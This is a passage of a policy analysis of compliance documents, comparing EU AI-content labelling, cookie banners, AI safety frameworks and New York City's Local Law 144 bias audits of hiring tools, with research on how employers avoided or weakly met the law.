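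Labels can also make unlabelled content seem more credible. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU about claims illustrated with real or AI-made pictures. Labels on the AI-made pictures made people less likely to believe false claims, as lawmakers would hope, but also less likely to believe true ones. People found false claims with unlabelled, human-made pictures more credible when other pictures were labelled than when none were. Labelling could, for example, make people more likely to believe that an old photograph of a real flood was taken yesterday.

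These experiments measured people's immediate reactions. They can't show what happens after people have seen the same icon every day for a year.

### How much content carries a mark

Before Article 50 applied, most AI-made content reached viewers without any label. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) found that only 38% of 50 widely used image generators had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% had visible deepfake labels.

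Even when AI-generated content carried a mark, platforms often didn't tell viewers. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which adds C2PA metadata, and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. In a test that the publication Indicator reported the same month, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube correctly labelled about 30% of 516 posts of AI-made pictures and videos.

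The side effect that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found is more serious when platforms label only some AI-made posts. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 posts in someone's feed are AI-made and the platform labels 30% of those. That leaves 910 posts without a label, of which 210 are AI-made. Anyone who assumes unlabelled posts are real will be wrong about 23% of them. If the platform labelled 90% of the AI-made posts, the figure would fall to about 4%.

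These tests provide a baseline for judging the new rules, but they don't measure how well the rules work. The deadline for older systems to add marks passed three days ago, and the deadline for making detectors work together is two months away. More companies have signed the code, which shows that they accept its format but not that more viewers now see a label.

### Why a label is not quite a banner

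Websites earn more when visitors accept cookies, so they have a reason to manipulate the choice, for example by enlarging the "accept" button or hiding the option to refuse on a second page. A label on AI-generated content only gives information, so there is no choice to manipulate.

Companies' interests still affect how they label content. An advertiser that expects a label to put customers off may make it small or argue that its picture isn't a deepfake. A cautious legal department may label everything, since a missing label can lead to a fine but Article 50 has no penalty for an unnecessary one. If a retoucher's minor correction and an invented war scene both carry an "AI" icon, people will learn to ignore it. The exceptions for standard editing should help prevent this, but the Commission's broad reading of "deepfake" means that more content needs a label.

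Labels may be easier to check than most documents AI companies produce. A campaign group could collect adverts from a platform's public archive, run them through the providers' free detectors and look for realistic AI-made scenes without a label. Advertisers can't claim the exemption for personal use. Someone would still have to judge which adverts were deepfakes, and the method would work only for generators that mark their output and platforms that preserve the marks. But noyb found hundreds of unlawful cookie banners in much the same way.

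## Which drafting and enforcement choices limited the drift

Applied to eight documents, from the cookie banner to the AI label, the four questions get these answers.

| Document | What the duty was meant to secure | Who chose the form | Can an outsider check it? | What happened to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | People control what websites store on and read from their devices | Website owners, vendors and an advertising association | Yes, with software | More sites let people refuse, but many still track those who do |
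| Privacy notice | People understand how firms use their data and can object | Legislators listed the contents; firms and policy generators wrote the text | The wording, but not whether it is true | Notices cover more, but are longer and harder to read |
| GDPR impact assessment | Firms find and reduce harm before it happens | Firms and software vendors | Rarely | Unknown overall; a few assessments changed or stopped a project |
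| Model Report under the EU Code | AI companies manage systemic risks | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | The AI Office can, but the public can't | Too early to tell; two signatories have had serious incidents |
| Training-data summary | Copyright holders and others can enforce their rights | The AI Office | Whether it is complete, but not whether it is accurate | OpenAI and Anthropic describe kinds of website instead of naming sites |
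| System card | No legal duty at first; researchers wanted users to know where a model fails | Researchers, then AI companies | In part, but companies often leave out details needed to repeat a test | More detail on safety tests, less on whether a model suits a particular job |
| Safety framework | Companies manage catastrophic risks | AI companies, before legislators made the frameworks binding | Only where the promise is precise | Some companies added safeguards; some promises became vaguer |
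| AI label | AI-generated content deceives fewer people | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | Often, if the invisible mark survives | Too early to tell |

The cookie banner and the internal impact assessment fit Edelman's theory, because companies and their suppliers decided what form they took. The training-data summary doesn't fit it, because the AI Office designed the summary and large providers still avoided answering its most useful question.

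The cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to credit the result to any one drafting choice. A New York City law on hiring software comes closer to a test because it specified the calculation that firms had to publish and required an independent auditor to do it, but left employers to decide whether the law covered them.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Many employers use software to screen job applicants, and it can be biased or wrong. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an AI interview app that gave a reporter 6 out of 9 for English after she answered its questions entirely in German.

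New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

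The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

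American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers don't have to take any specific action after a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. Published results were meant to let applicants avoid biased tools and to push employers towards fairer ones.

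### Employers decide whether they are covered

The New York City Council's law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The department then defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

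Suppose two banks buy the same tool to score job applicants. The first bases its hiring decisions 40% on the score, 35% on the interview and 25% on the CV. The second bases them 40% on the score, 45% on the interview and 15% on the CV. Only the first bank needs an audit, even though both give the score the same weight. Applicants can't see these weights, so they can't tell which bank the law covers.

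New York's definition lets employers avoid the law's requirements without buying different software, much as the token human reviewer imagined by Yew and colleagues would under the AI Act. In *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), 17 experts and practitioners described how the audits worked in practice. The researchers concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

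### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

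The study doesn't establish how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one and consider it exempt. It might also have sent its notices by email, or hidden a bad audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no document can't tell whether the law required one.

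Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants. Neither limit affects the main finding, which is that researchers could count the employers that complied but not those the law required to comply. A larger sample would have had the same problem.

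Other duties depend on facts that are easier to see. A visitor with the right software can find out whether a website sets advertising cookies, and an AI company can't easily deny having released a general-purpose model. SB 53's duties depend on revenue and computing power, which are less visible but don't depend on how much weight a manager gives a score. Wright and colleagues similarly recommend that the law on hiring tools cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

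That would cover many low-risk tools and raise costs. It would also remove a reason for employers to rely less on software, which is a possible benefit of the present rule. Even so, the job seeker would know that an audit should exist.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and the publishers included about 2% of the Fortune 500. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work because the city had no public register. Employers posted their reports in different parts of their websites, as PDFs or web pages, and some replaced old audits with new ones at the same address.

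Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8 and suspected that employers were withholding bad results. Auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In the larger collection, however, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures aren't directly comparable because an audit contains many ratios. The second still shows that employers published some unfavourable results, although nobody knows how many others they withheld.

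The precise formula also didn't guarantee a meaningful number. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.84. Another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and their ratio would fall to 0.70. If all 20 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.03.

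Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, because it assigns all the missing applicants to whichever group is being examined. When the researchers assumed the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

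Auditors had even more discretion over which data to use. An auditor with too little real data may use "test data", for which the department set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data, and some contained scores that the auditor had generated at random. An auditor can perform the required calculation on such scores without showing how the tool treats real applicants.

### How the city checked

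In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement and called the city's system ineffective. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

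The department examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some of which concerned the auditors' independence and the data they used. The department has not agreed to investigate all of them. It had rarely asked the city's own technology office for help.

Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, closer checks of audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, saying it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Given null compliance, one would expect no such evidence whether or not employers were obeying the law.

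Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the figures agrees with DLA Piper's. The sources disagree more about the department's powers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement.

The department may become more active anyway. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who can issue subpoenas and has taken an interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools now.

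New York had both weak enforcement and employer discretion, so the case doesn't show how much each contributed. But with better complaint handling alone, an applicant still wouldn't know that an employer had used a tool and quietly decided it was exempt.

### Fixed forms and free text

New York's published audits are easier to criticise than most privacy assessments because the city required particular numbers. The training-data template also requires specific information, so readers can see that OpenAI listed categories of website in a field meant for domain names. Safety frameworks are written in free text, which is harder to hold a company to. Stelling and colleagues found phrases in them such as "may consider" in place of commitments.

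Forms help most when the rules also define what goes into them. Local Law 144 specified how to calculate a ratio but left auditors to decide much about the data behind it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also left open how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The weaknesses appeared largely in these areas. Similarly, some sites added a reject button to their cookie banners but put obstacles on the page for withdrawing consent.

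An impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The city's rules include examples of what an audit must contain, but these didn't prevent the disagreement. If employers had to submit their audits to the city, a simple automatic check could catch ratios above 1.

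### Procedure or outcome

An employer can comply with Local Law 144 even if the evidence it publishes shows that its tool strongly favours one group. This makes the law an unusually clear test of requiring a procedure but no particular result. The EU Code of Practice is stricter because a signatory must keep a model off the market if its risk is unacceptable, but the company defines what is acceptable.

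Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Employers must also disclose their use of AI to employees, but they can't defend a discriminatory tool just by showing that they completed the right form.

Under an outcome rule, someone still has to prove the outcome. A rejected applicant in Illinois sees only their own result, not the selection rates for thousands of people. New York's audit produces the figures such an applicant would need. The two laws would work better together than either does alone if employers couldn't avoid the audit.

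Employers currently have reason not to publish a bad audit, because it could help a federal regulator or a private claimant sue them for discrimination. The city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Wright and colleagues suggest that a lawyer might reasonably see a fine as a smaller risk than publishing evidence for a larger case. SB 53 creates a related problem because a company that makes a precise safety promise has more to lose than one that makes a vague promise.

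Legislators could offer employers a safe harbour from liability for what they disclose, but this could repeat the outcome of the court cases that Edelman studied, in which an employer's procedures became its defence. Connecticut has chosen a middle course in a law that takes effect in October 2027. According to Cunningham and Witt, using an automated tool will be no defence to a discrimination claim, but courts may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. The law's effect will depend largely on whether judges read the test results or merely note that a test took place.

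### Whether the reader can do anything

Local Law 144 relies on job seekers to act on what they read. Wright and colleagues found this unrealistic. Their trained students typically clicked through 19 pages in searches that failed to find an audit, and none of the reports explained the results well enough to guide a decision.

Even an applicant who understood the report would have few choices. Employers must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation, such as one for a disability, but don't have to offer everyone a human reviewer. Most applicants who distrust a tool can only decline to apply. They also have no figures for the employer's human recruiters, who might be more biased.

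Compliance documents have stayed closer to their purpose when their readers had some power to act on them. The Dutch government could make Microsoft change its software because it was a very large customer. A website visitor needs much less power, because one click on a working reject button is enough to refuse cookies. The owner of a news site can use a training-data summary to block a crawler in future, but not to find out what the crawler has already taken.

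This suggests that legislators should decide who a document is for before deciding what form it takes. For example, an impact ratio might be useful to a civil rights agency that can compare hundreds of employers, even if it is useless to someone applying for one job.

### Whether software can check it

Software has made the biggest practical difference to cookie banners because it let researchers measure thousands of sites and let noyb prepare complaints in bulk. California's opt-out signal gives investigators an even simpler test. By contrast, researchers studying hiring audits had to copy some tables by hand.

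Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public register in a machine-readable format. Old audits would stay available, and each would identify the version of the tool and the period its data covers. This would be one of the easiest improvements to make because it doesn't require better auditing methods.

Firms may improve only what the software measures. A crawler can count reject buttons more easily than it can follow data between companies' servers, and some sites with a reject button still set cookies after a user refuses them. Software can also find an empty field in an audit, but it can't tell that an applicant's score came from a random number generator unless the auditor says so.

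### Who is liable for the vendor's work

Most employers rent their hiring tools, so the vendor usually has the software and much of the data, but Local Law 144 puts the duty on the employer. Groves and colleagues say this is partly because many vendors are based outside the city, which limits its authority over them. The auditors they interviewed had great difficulty getting data from both vendors and employers.

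Sharing a vendor's audit is cheap, and the rules allow employers to pool their data. But a pooled result can hide how a particular employer uses the tool. One firm might advance everyone who scores above 50 while another sets the cut-off at 80, and these cut-offs could affect demographic groups quite differently. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

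Cookie law has also mostly penalized the vendors' customers rather than the vendors. Careful customers may then demand better products, but the vendors had little legal reason to lead the improvement in banners. Dimova and colleagues found no sign that they did.

None of the cases shows what would happen if vendors were fully liable. Belgium's dispute with IAB Europe concerned the body that wrote a standard, which was held responsible for only part of the system. Vendor liability is appealing where one company's settings reach thousands of customers, but it would be unfair if a customer had deliberately switched off the lawful option. A sensible division would hold vendors liable for their defaults and for what they advertise, and customers for the changes they make.

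### Whether anyone has to look again

A bias audit under Local Law 144 expires after a year. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the others may have had no follow-up because the employer stopped using the tool. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, so a new audit didn't always provide new evidence.

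Renewing a document each year also doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the form itself. If the calculation leaves out an important group, every yearly audit will leave it out too. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a wider study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. The study could show what the audits miss, but it comes several years after employers and auditors settled into their habits.

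Europe has been slower to revise its cookie rule, which legislators last rewrote in 2009. A review date in the original law would have forced them to consider cookie banners before they spread to most of the web, though it might not have produced a better rule.

### Guidance, fines and complaints

Guidance helps only if it explains the duty without narrowing it. In Europe, guidance on cookie banners was associated with better compliance, though it may not have caused it. New York also had guidance, in the form of detailed rules and answers to common questions, but the rules contained a narrow definition that let employers avoid being covered by the law.

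The case for large fines rests mainly on France, where many smaller sites made the same changes as Google and Facebook. The fault was easy to describe, so other companies knew what to fix. They might learn less from a large fine for an inadequate impact assessment, because they could respond by writing a longer document.

Mass complaints worked for noyb because anyone can see a cookie banner. In New York, the department waited for complaints about software that applicants couldn't see, and it received very few. A legislature that relies on complaints needs to ensure that the person harmed can recognise a violation, which is another reason for a public register and a clear definition.

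When the important facts are inside a company, regulators can request information that a complainant can't get. New York's officials could ask an employer how much weight it gives a score and then watch someone use the tool. The AI Office has started by sending written questions to AI companies, but there isn't enough evidence yet to judge the effect. The late rush of training-data summaries suggests that the prospect of a fine may matter more than a request alone.

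### Checking what firms declare

The Comptroller's second review of the same 32 companies is a good argument for independent verification. The reviewers only had to examine the documents more thoroughly, and didn't need a new law or better disclosure by employers. METR did something comparable when it read both versions of Anthropic's risk report and found the private one less reassuring.

Hiring an outside auditor doesn't guarantee an independent audit. In New York the employer or vendor chooses the auditor, and the department doesn't approve or license auditors. The law bars auditors who have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the company, but it can't stop auditors from wanting to be hired again. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, but they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

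Legislators could weaken that incentive by having the regulator assign auditors or redo a random sample of their audits. Either would cost public money. Redoing a sample seems the better first step, because even if the regulator checked only a few audits, every auditor would know theirs could be among them. The regulator would also learn which parts of the form people misunderstand.

### The argument for flexible rules

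Detailed forms can produce the box-ticking they are meant to prevent. Nearly every New York audit covered only the groups the law required, although the department described its requirements as a minimum. These audits therefore left out age and disability, even though the first American settlement over algorithmic hiring bias concerned age.

Vendors also build products around the law's minimum requirements. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* how their company adapted its broader auditing method to Local Law 144's specific requirements and turned it into software to "streamline employer compliance". The paper openly discusses the law's shortcomings. Such a tool can save a small employer money, but an employer that wants only to comply has little reason to pay for the broader method.

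Precise definitions also encourage firms to design around them. Yew and colleagues recall that when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the definition. A broader rule about risky new crops might have covered them.

Companies make a related complaint about the AI Act. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, and recorded objections to excessive and repetitive paperwork. Some firms responded to the Act with "vague compliance" or "calculated non-compliance". The study recommends replacing rigid provisions with performance-based criteria and matching the amount of documentation to the risk. An industry association supported the work, but participating civil society groups warned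 against using simplification to weaken people's rights.

Some scholars go further and favour "new governance", in which legislators set broad goals and regulators work out the details with companies and others as they learn. The EU Code of Practice has some of these features. But companies may use their role in the process to lower the standard. Krawiec (2019), in *Let's Talk*, applies Edelman's work to financial regulation and argues that powerful firms can influence a law twice, first by lobbying over the text and then by interpreting it. She says that ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures and legal intermediaries encourage symbolic compliance.

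Krawiec's account counts against a law that is vague about both outcomes and methods. It doesn't require a long form, because a law can measure outcomes clearly and leave methods flexible. SB 53 comes close to being vague about both, because a company chooses its own safety rules and decides how demanding they are. Google DeepMind replaced a numerical threshold with a "substantial" acceleration, which shows how easily a company can drop a measure that nobody requires.

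Rules about effects on people can be quite precise even when the technology is changing quickly, but rules about how to test a model need more flexibility. A law that had required Anthropic's clearest tests of dangerous capabilities would now be out of date. An impact ratio measures what happened to applicants, so an auditor can still apply it to a simple questionnaire or the newest AI model.

These cases can't show whether fixed or flexible duties work better overall, because none includes both versions of the same duty under equally strong enforcement. American hiring law may soon provide a closer comparison. From October 2027, New York City's audit requirement, Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects and Connecticut's requirement for detailed notices will all be in force, in some cases for the same software. Researchers could compare the results if they can get hiring data from all three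 places, including from employers that say their tools are exempt.
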